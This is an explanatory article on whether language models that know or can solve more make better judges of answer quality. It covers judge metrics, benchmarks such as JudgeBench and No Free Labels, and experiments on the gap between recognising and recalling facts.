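# Does knowing more make a model a better judge of quality?

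## What a judge is, and how knowledge and judging are measured

A language model judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that grades text, usually another model's answer. Developers use judges because a simple program cannot check a chatbot's free prose against an answer key, and because human graders are slow and expensive. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) add that older automatic measures often miss fluency and coherence.

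A judge's verdicts feed into decisions about which models to release, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. Yet judges make a fair number of mistakes in both directions, and according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation systems either treat the verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb. Researchers disagree about whether the model that knows most is also the best judge.

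### Judges, verifiers and reward models

A prompted judge is a model that grades answers by following a written prompt, and it needs no special training to do this. The prompt contains the question, one or more answers to grade and the criteria. The judge returns a score, a label or a choice, often with an explanation. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for the reasoning first, then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

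A verifier is a judge whose only task is to say whether an answer is correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function V(x, r) that takes a problem x and a response r and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The verifiers in the study write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. Verifiers are commonly used to filter answers when a model attempts the same problem many times, with the verifier discarding the attempts it rejects.

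A reward model takes in a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, higher for better answers. Developers usually make one by training a language model on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train another model. Reward models are no longer clearly separate from judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training in which language models serve as the reward models, even on tasks whose answers nobody can check mechanically.

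A judge can grade one answer at a time or choose between two. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that comparing pairs is central to collecting preferences, while marking a student's work requires a score on a single answer. Results from one format do not always hold in the other. Li and colleagues describe how a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them side by side.

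The two formats also differ in what counts as chance. When one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong, a coin toss picks the right one half the time. But judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) shows each pair twice with the order swapped and counts contradictory verdicts as an error. Under that rule, a judge that tossed a fresh coin for every verdict would score about 25%, so a judge that scores below the 50% the paper marks as random guessing may still be doing better than chance. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has its judges grade single answers instead, on the grounds that a pair turns grading into a multiple-choice question, which the judge may simply solve.

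Some judges also see a reference answer to grade against, which changes how much they need to know. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gave judges trivia questions with the accepted answers, so the judges mostly had to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing. Many still sometimes erred when the candidate answer matched the reference word for word. Without a reference, a judge has to rely on what it already knows or can work out. Most tests of whether knowledge helps judging therefore withhold the reference, as Zhou and colleagues do, or supply it to see what changes.

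### Scoring the judge

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly according to an answer key. Two judges grade all 100 answers without seeing the key. Judge A accepts every answer. Judge B rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (true positives, TP) | 80 | 64 |
| Correct answers rejected (false negatives, FN) | 0 | 16 |
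| Wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN) | 0 | 16 |
| Raw agreement with the key | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the key. It is the same for both judges, even though Judge A doesn't evaluate the answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the mean of these two rates. Judge A gets 0.5, the value for guessing.

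F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It doesn't count wrong answers that the judge rejected, so Judge A scores slightly higher than Judge B.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. The formula is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same number of answers at random. Judge A accepts 100% of the answers and 80% are correct, so p_e is 1.00 × 0.80 + 0.00 × 0.20 = 0.80. That equals its raw agreement, so kappa is 0. Judge B accepts 68 answers and rejects 32, so p_e is 0.68 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.608. Its raw agreement is also 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.608) / (1 − 0.608), or 0.49.

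Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of correct answers. If Judge B's two rates stay at 0.80, its kappa is 0.60 when 50 of 100 answers are correct and 0.22 when 95 are. Its balanced accuracy is 0.80 in both cases. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this reason and because judges are used to compare models. If a fraction x of a model's answers is correct, a judge will mark a fraction TPR·x + (1 − TNR)·(1 − x) as correct. The reported gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which rises with balanced accuracy. For Judge B the multiplier is 0.6, so it reports a true lead of ten points as six. For Judge A it is zero, and every model gets full marks. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

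Real judges show the same divergence between measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a case with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Thakur and colleagues found that judges agreeing with humans on more than 90% of answers could still give a model an overall score more than ten points away from the human one. (They first used Cohen's kappa, then switched to the closely related Scott's pi because of theoretical problems with kappa.) Some judges err towards strictness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. The published counts give a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.97, which reveal a strictness that can't be seen from the raw agreement of 88.3%.

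The largest comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges, the newest from March 2026. It found raw agreement with human preferences of about 0.85, but a kappa of only about 0.48. With two evenly split labels, raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure excludes pairs that humans called ties, which probably accounts for much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, so chance agreement is unlikely to explain all of it.

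### What counts as knowing

Measuring what a model knows is harder than scoring its verdicts. *Inside-Out* (2025) notes that the field has no clear definition of what it means for a language model to know something. Studies of judges therefore use proxies for knowledge.

The most common measure of knowledge is average solving ability, meaning how often the model itself answers questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues sample 64 answers to each problem, take the share that is correct, and average over all problems. The measure is easy to compare across models, but it doesn't show which questions a model can solve. Two models that both score 60% may fail on different questions. A model with a higher average is also likely to be better at reasoning and following instructions, so a link between its average and its judging may not come from knowledge.

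A finer measure of knowledge is whether the judge can answer the question it is grading. Lin and colleagues put each question to the judge, record whether it answers correctly, and separately have it grade another model's answer. *No Free Labels* (2025) also relates a judge's grading to its ability to answer the same question. But a judge may guess the right answer, especially in multiple choice, or answer wrongly because it failed to retrieve knowledge it has.

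Such hidden knowledge is common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. For instance, a model may know where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when given the venue. Reversed questions like this were harder for nearly all the models to answer unaided, but no harder when the models were given options to choose from. A judge is given a candidate answer, so its task is closer to multiple choice, and its solving ability may therefore understate the knowledge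 it can use.

The strictest measure of knowledge is exposure to a fact in training. Exposure to real facts is nearly impossible to estimate because training sets are enormous and developers rarely disclose them in full. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoid this problem by inventing facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and training models on ten paraphrases of each, which lets them control how often each fact appears. However, exposure does not guarantee that a model can use a fact, and we can learn little from isolated facts about reasoning, which seems to depend on many scattered training examples.

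### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To test whether better solvers make better judges, researchers typically compare models' solving ability with their judging accuracy. On one set of problems, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Models differ in many ways, so even a perfect match between the two measures would not show that knowing more makes a model a better judge.

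One way to test whether knowledge improves judging is to check whether a single model judges better on the questions it can solve. This removes differences between models but introduces differences between questions. Lin and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging answers to college-level exam questions, reached an F1 of 91% on questions it had solved itself and 35% on those it had not. But F1 also depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that accepts every answer scores 89% when 80% of the answers are correct and 33% when 20% are. Questions the judge can't solve are probably hard for the models it is grading too, so more of the answers to them will be wrong. After splitting the answers by whether they were correct, Lin and colleagues concluded that the mix of right and wrong answers influenced the scores more than the judge's own success did. A fair test therefore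 has to hold the correctness of the candidate answers fixed when comparing solved and unsolved questions.

Only an experiment can show whether adding knowledge to a model improves its judging. The experimenter either trains the model on new facts or puts the missing information in its prompt, then has it grade again. Davidson and colleagues train the model and use control tasks to check that it has not deteriorated in other respects.

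The answers can differ. Stronger models could be better judges because they reason more carefully, in which case teaching a weak model more facts would barely improve its judging. Giving a judge a fact it lacks could also correct its verdict on one question without changing which of two models is the better judge overall.

### Correctness and wider quality

Quality covers more than correctness. Li and colleagues list fluency, coherence and completeness alongside accuracy among the things judges assess. For Tan and colleagues, an answer must first follow the instructions, then be correct, and only then should style count. If a model is asked for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona", although wrong, is a better response than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question.

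Correctness can be checked against an answer key, at least in mathematics, programming and factual questions. The only standard for clarity or usefulness is what people prefer, so a judge's "accuracy" on these qualities means how often it agrees with people. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), for example, defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the same answer as a human annotator.

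The choice of standard affects which judges look good. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively right, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Most of the evidence on knowledge and judging concerns correctness, because researchers can measure both there. That evidence may not carry over to judgments of style or usefulness, where knowing more facts may matter much less.

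Even for judging correctness, there are three views of how much a model needs to know. The first is that a model can grade only what it can answer. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on a version of this view, in which a model that cannot answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The second is that recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing one. Davidson and colleagues, like many others, call this advantage the generation-verification gap. The third is that judging is a separate skill from knowing, which would explain why Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well models answer and how well they judge.

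## The view that a model can grade only what it can answer

The obvious way to grade an answer without a reference is to work out the answer and compare it with the candidate's. A judge that does this and gets the question wrong will reject correct answers and accept wrong ones that share its mistake. If judges mostly work this way, a model's ability to solve problems limits how well it can judge.

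If a model can grade only what it can answer, it should judge well on the questions it can answer and badly on the rest, and giving it the right answer should close most of the gap. *No Free Labels* tests both predictions. Better solvers should also be better judges, and the best-known evidence on that comes from JudgeBench.

### A test with expert answers

Nine analysts at a financial services company helped write 80 two-part conversations for *No Free Labels*, first released in 2025 and revised in April 2026. The conversations contain 160 questions, each with a reference answer, and a question took about an hour to write and check. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years and makes three payments totalling $21,000. The model has to work out the expense for the first nine months under the accounting standard IFRS 16. The answer is $7,875, although the company has paid only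 $3,000 by then. To answer correctly, a model must know that the standard allows a simpler treatment for cheap assets such as phones, and then do the arithmetic.

Another 40 questions come from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, which supplies reference answers written by GPT-4. The researchers found wrong results or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 references. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that relied on this reference would mark correct answers wrong. The researchers corrected the references before using the questions.

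Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or not sure. The analysts graded the finance answers, and the researchers helped with the MT-Bench ones. One wrong part made the whole answer incorrect. All three graders gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the answers. The study dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure. That left 1,036 answers for single grading and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

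Five of the six models then served as judges (Gemma's output was too erratic). Each judge gave five verdicts and the majority counted. Judges saw every pair in both orders, and a contradictory result counted as a tie. The judges had also answered the questions, so the study split their verdicts by whether the experts had marked the judge's own answer correct. The table shows agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. "Solved" and "failed" refer to the judge's own answer.

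| Judge | Pairs, solved | Pairs, failed | Pairs, failed, with human reference | Single, solved | Single, failed | Single, failed, with human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
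| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

When GPT-4o judged pairs without a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had solved and 0.30 on questions it had failed. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, kappa fell from 0.67 to −0.08, which is no better than chance. With a human reference, kappa on the failed questions rose to 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for Phi-4.

The pairs are better evidence than the single grades because half the answers in them are right, whether or not the judge solved the question. Single grading shows the same drop for four of the judges, but Yi's two figures are too close to tell apart. A reworded prompt gave similar results.

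The researchers also had each judge grade with its own answer to the question as a reference. In pairwise grading, this raised all five judges' kappas on questions they had answered correctly (GPT-4o's went from 0.78 to 0.86, Phi-4's from 0.67 to 0.88). On questions they had answered incorrectly, no judge improved, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. This would be expected if judges grade by comparing the candidates with their own answer. The pattern was less regular in single grading, where two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did somewhat better with their own wrong answer as a reference than with no reference.

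Who wrote the reference apparently matters little, so long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had solved, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had verified. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. A reference from an unrelated question gave 0.50, about the same as none. Wrong references mainly made judges reject correct answers, but in one case GPT-4o identified that the reference had confused annuities with individual retirement accounts and accepted the correct answer.

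A weak model with the right answer in its prompt can judge better than a strong model without it. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46.3% of the finance questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 68.1%. In single grading, Qwen with human references had an overall kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. Qwen's lead was narrower in pairwise grading, with an F1 of 0.85 against 0.82.

### What else could explain the drop

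The samples are small. GPT-4o failed only about 60 of the 200 questions, and its kappas on them have margins of error of 0.09 for pairs and 0.14 for single grades. Experts decided whether a judge "could" answer a question by grading a single answer, so some of the sorting was luck. All six models date from 2024. The researchers chose variety over newer models because each new model's answers would have needed another round of expert grading.

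A larger problem is that the questions a judge fails are generally harder than those it solves. Wrong answers to hard questions may be more difficult for anyone to spot, so difficulty could lower kappa even if the judge's own answer had no effect. Lin and colleagues, who found only a weak link between answering and judging, raise this kind of objection.

The human references partly answer this objection. GPT-4o graded the same answers with and without them, and its kappa on the questions it had failed rose from 0.30 without references to 0.83 with them. So the errors in those answers were not too subtle for GPT-4o to detect once it had the right answer. But a reference also makes the task easier, because the judge can compare two texts instead of working through the problem, so we can't infer that GPT-4o would have reached 0.83 if it had been able to solve the questions itself. A cleaner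 test would compare, on each question, the judges that solved it with those that failed it.

The judges also graded pairs that included their own answers. Each pair holds answers from two of the six models, so on average a judge wrote one of the answers in a third of the pairs. Its own answer is the correct one in the pair if it solved the question and the incorrect one if it failed. A judge that favours its own writing would therefore look better on solved questions and worse on failed ones, regardless of what it knew. In single grading, *No Free Labels* found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. I suspect this bias explains only part of a fall as large as Phi-4's, since most pairs did not include the judge's own answer.

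### JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the assumption that a model judges poorly where it answers unreliably. They took questions with known answers from college-level exams, reasoning puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Of 1,400 exam questions, 347 passed this filter. A second model rechecked the marking because the program had marked some correct answers wrong for their formatting. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

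GPT-4o wrote both answers in each JudgeBench pair, so they are similar in style and a judge can't choose between them by favouring one model's writing. Superficial comparison also works poorly. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares texts by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, which was indistinguishable from chance.

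The first results were poor. GPT-4o picked the right answer in 50.9% of pairs with a plain prompt, and in 56.6% with a prompt that told it to answer the question first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the ordinary chat models at 64.3%. Most models trained specifically as judges scored below 50%, partly because their verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the answers changed, as happened on 60% of pairs with JudgeLM-7B. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as close to random guessing, though chance is about 25% under their scoring rule, which uses the verdicts from both orders.

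Tan and colleagues also tested their assumption by building 270 further pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, as the assumption predicts. But GPT-4o did slightly better on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%). They suggest that Claude, as the stronger reasoner, wrote pairs that were harder for all judges. They may be right, but harder pairs would also explain some of the fall in Claude's score.

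Tan and colleagues compared how well four models solved problems with how well they judged pairs of answers, and the overall scores were close. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, solved 57.7% of the problems and judged 56.9% of the pairs correctly. The largest gap was for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 40.3% and judged 47.1% correctly. The four models ranked in the same order on both measures. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge a pair is highly correlated with the ability to solve the problem.

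Solving and judging scores match closely overall but differ widely within subjects. In coding, all four models were better solvers than judges. Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while Gemini solved 64.3% and judged 26.2%. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where Gemini solved 37.5% and judged 64.3%. These gaps partly cancel out in the overall scores. If a model could grade only what it could answer, Gemini should not have judged so well in mathematics. Claude's lower judging score in coding must also have had some cause other than a failure to solve the problems.

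The two percentages are also not on the same scale. Guessing would score about 10% when solving an exam question with ten options, but 25% when judging. The filter also removed every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, which pulled its solving score towards the middle. So the near match between GPT-4o's solving and judging rates means little. The shared ranking is more informative, but it rests on four models from 2024, and each overall judging score is based on 350 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about five points either way.

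The scores of the reward models that Tan and colleagues tested are similarly hard to compare with those of judges. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't contradict itself when the order changes, and guessing would earn it 50%. One with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3%, above the 56.9% of the far larger Llama 3.1 405B as a judge, but the difference in scoring makes this weaker evidence than it looks that judging doesn't need much solving ability.

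### JudgeBench scores since 2025

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, soon did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4% and its o3-mini 80.9%. In September 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues reported in *RLBFF* that a reward model from the chip maker NVIDIA scored 81.4%, which put it first on the public leaderboard. The table gives some of the scores by subject. The GPT-4o and o3-mini rows come from Tan and colleagues, and the Qwen rows from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report of an open model whose developers needed a judge for training. The overall column weights every pair equally.

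| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.4 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 81.7 |

The two o3-mini rows show the same model, with the same stored knowledge, using different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised the overall score by ten points. Most of the gain came on reasoning and coding, while the knowledge questions improved by less than five points. More reasoning probably made o3-mini a better solver too, so the result is compatible with the view that a model can grade only what it can answer. But it also shows that being able to answer a question involves more than knowing facts.

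A judge's grading procedure can matter even more. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed procedure to ordinary models with no training as judges. The judge lists the differences in substance between two answers, writes weighted criteria to fit them, and compares the answers on each criterion on a scale from −2 to 2. A program then averages the results. With this procedure, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 93.3% on JudgeBench and Qwen3-235B scored 91.6%. The same version of Qwen3-235B scored 75.1% in the table above, and 74.3% when Jia and colleagues ran it with another team's rubric method. Scoring rules may explain some of the difference, but a gap of more than 15 points between runs of one model is hard to attribute to the model's knowledge.

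Size made little difference under this procedure. Qwen3-8B scored 89.5%, two points behind a model from the same family with almost thirty times as many parameters, and ahead of the 30-billion-parameter version at 86.4%. A bigger model usually stores more facts, so this result counts against the idea that knowledge sets the limit. It counts less against the claim that a model must be able to solve a problem to grade it, because Jia and colleagues do not report how many of the 350 problems each model could solve, and Qwen3-8B may be able to solve most of them.

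By late 2026, small, fast models could judge well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) proposes fast decision models as replacements for judges that write out their reasoning, and reports that they score 81.1–84.6% on the original pairs. At 93.3%, gpt-oss-120b gets only about two dozen of the 350 pairs wrong, so JudgeBench has little room left to separate the best judges, though it can still identify weak ones. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that CompassJudger2-7B, a model built for judging, scored 49.7% on stable accuracy, which penalises verdicts that change with the order of the answers.

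### Choosing the best solver as judge

*No Free Labels* concludes that a judge can be trusted only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference answer. This implies that a developer without reference answers should use the best available solver as the judge.

Some evaluators already do something close to this. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes the three strongest models of the previous half-year and picks as judge the one whose verdicts best predict how other models perform. The errors were similar when the researchers repeated the work across 16 newer models with each of the three as judge, so the choice of judge hardly mattered among models near the top.

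Paying for the best solver as a judge may also bring little benefit. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared judges on 200 human-graded written proofs. Failing every proof would have matched the human verdict 71.5% of the time, so a useful judge had to beat that. On the pass/fail decision, gpt-oss-120b did no worse than Claude Opus 4.7, at about a hundredth of the cost. The expensive models were still better at ranking the proofs by quality. Claude's scores correlated at 0.715 with the human ones, against 0.62–0.68 for the cheap judges. But gpt-oss-120b is itself a capable solver, so this comparison can show whether extra solving ability helps a judge but not whether a judge can manage without any.

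*Apertus 1.5* chose its judge by testing candidates on three judging benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B matched or beat the much larger Qwen3-235B on all three, and it ran on one machine instead of four. The choice doesn't contradict the rule, because Qwen3.6-27B is newer and may be the better solver despite its size. But it suggests that developers who can measure judging directly don't need to infer it from solving scores.

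The rule helps least with the questions that matter most when testing a new model, those that even the best solver often gets wrong. If the view is right, no available model can reliably grade those questions alone. *No Free Labels* recommends that people at least verify the reference answers, even if a model writes them.

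## The view that recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing one

Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra over Sydney when offered both. If the same is true of language models, a model can grade answers to questions it would get wrong itself, and developers have some hope of checking answers to questions that even the best model fails to solve.

This advantage, the generation-verification gap, also matters for training, because a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones could learn without an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for giving the answer it produced most often. The model at first improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers, but could later collapse into repeating one wrong answer.

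### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues separate factual, computational and aesthetic gaps, because there are different reasons to expect each.

The factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. Psychologists have long studied this difference in people, and many think the two rely on partly separate mechanisms. To verify a fact, a language model only has to choose between "true" and "false", but to state it, the model has to pick the right tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. A similar reason comes from statistical learning theory, where learning the boundary between right and wrong answers is generally easier than learning how likely every possible answer is.

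The computational gap is the difference between checking a solution and finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 10,403 takes some searching, but checking 101 and 103 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists study this difference through P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. How much easier checking is depends on what the answer contains. In the telephone-lease question from *No Free Labels*, a judge shown only the figure $7,875 has to do the accounting itself. If the answer includes its working, the judge can follow the steps.

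The aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and producing it. Many people can tell that Shakespeare wrote well without being able to write like him, and models sometimes prefer a stronger model's answers to their own even though they can't produce answers as good. The ability to recognise such quality probably comes from training text too scattered to trace, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues study facts instead.

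### Scoring both abilities

To compare answering with checking, Davidson and colleagues imagine a user who either asks a model for a fact or proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. Let α be the share of proposed answers that are wrong. The scores, which they call utilities, are:

- Generation: U_G = the average probability that the model gives the correct answer
- Verification: U_V = (1 − α) × TPR + α × TNR
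- Corrected verification: U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

The correction subtracts the score that a model would get by always giving the more likely verdict. Suppose 10% of the proposed answers are wrong. A model that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its U_V is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The correction subtracts 0.9 and leaves 0, because the model's verdicts carry no information. A judge that correctly classifies 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones scores 0.8, or −0.1 after the correction. Its verdicts carry some information, but a user who has to act on them would do better to accept every answer. When half the answers are wrong, U_V is balanced accuracy, and the same judge's corrected score is 0.3.

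The score also depends on which wrong answers the user proposes. It takes very little knowledge to reject "Banana" as the capital of France, and more to reject "London".

U_G and U_V are not on the same scale. A model that knows nothing will almost never state an obscure fact correctly, but it can get half of the true-or-false questions right by guessing. So a U_V above U_G doesn't by itself show that a model recognises facts it can't state. The corrected score doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect judge can score only 0.5 when half the proposals are wrong, and 0.1 when a tenth are wrong.

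### Teaching models invented facts

Davidson and colleagues taught models 150 invented facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, such as that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The models were trained on 1,500 plain statements of the facts, with no questions or verdicts, so they did not practise answering questions or judging answers.

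After each pass through the training text, the researchers asked the models to state each fact and to judge proposed answers. They asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of saying "true" would not raise a model's score. They also checked that the models had not begun to link the new names with everything, for instance by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria.

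The first phase tested how the models acquire facts. In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points a model verified facts well above chance while its generation score was near zero. With more training, generation caught up in most models, sooner in the larger ones, but it still lagged at the end in Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, fell steadily throughout, so a developer watching it could not tell whether a model was ready to answer questions about the new facts or only to check answers.

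In the second phase, the researchers continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. The ability to verify levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

Real facts show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and tested it on general trivia before and after. On one set of facts, its score on open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice score on the same facts hardly changed. But the medical questions were multiple choice too, so the training gave the model practice in that format. The model also still knew many of the answers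 it seemed to have lost. Of 300 that it had got right before training and wrong afterwards, 77% were too wordy or in the wrong format for the automatic marking. Showing the model four examples recovered 90% of the 300. Davidson and colleagues' result doesn't have this marking problem, because a separate language model also graded the answers and gave similar scores.

In the third phase, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact in the training text with a new one and continued training. The models began to give the new answers instead of the old ones, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. None of the new sentences mentioned that the old answer was wrong. Much real news also leaves this out. For example, an article about a new prime minister may not mention that the previous one has left office. A judge in this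 state would accept outdated answers that it would never give itself. Recognition can need less training than recall, but the knowledge behind it may be too weak to rule out a familiar wrong answer.

These experiments are simpler than real learning. The models could already answer questions, the facts came in short, clear sentences, and each fact involved only one step.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

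For commercial models, Davidson and colleagues used public attention as a rough substitute for exposure in training. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery from 2002 to 2024. News outlets cover the index widely and basketball scores less, and few people write about lottery numbers after the draw. The researchers made wrong answers by altering the right ones, by up to 2% for index values and up to ten points for basketball scores.

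The results fell into three regimes, depending on coverage. With too little coverage, models could neither state nor verify the facts. With more, they could verify facts they often failed to state, and with the most, they could do both. Recent events reached the third regime more often than older ones. The share index reached it earliest, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it in any year.

NBA games from around 2013 fall in the middle regime. GPT 5.4 stated 50% of these scores correctly. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about each score separately, and its errors on the two questions are independent, it will accept only Alice's 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. If they tossed a coin whenever it accepted both or neither, Alice would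 win 84% of the time overall. If GPT 5.4 recognised only the scores it could state and guessed on the rest, she would win 75% of the time. This nine-point difference is larger than the margins of error, so the model probably did recognise some scores that it couldn't state.

The averages across all three subjects are less favourable to this view. The table compares them with (1 + U_G) / 2, the score each model would get if it recognised only the facts it could state and guessed on the rest.

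| Model | Facts stated correctly (U_G) | Balanced accuracy when verifying (U_V) | Expected from stated facts plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
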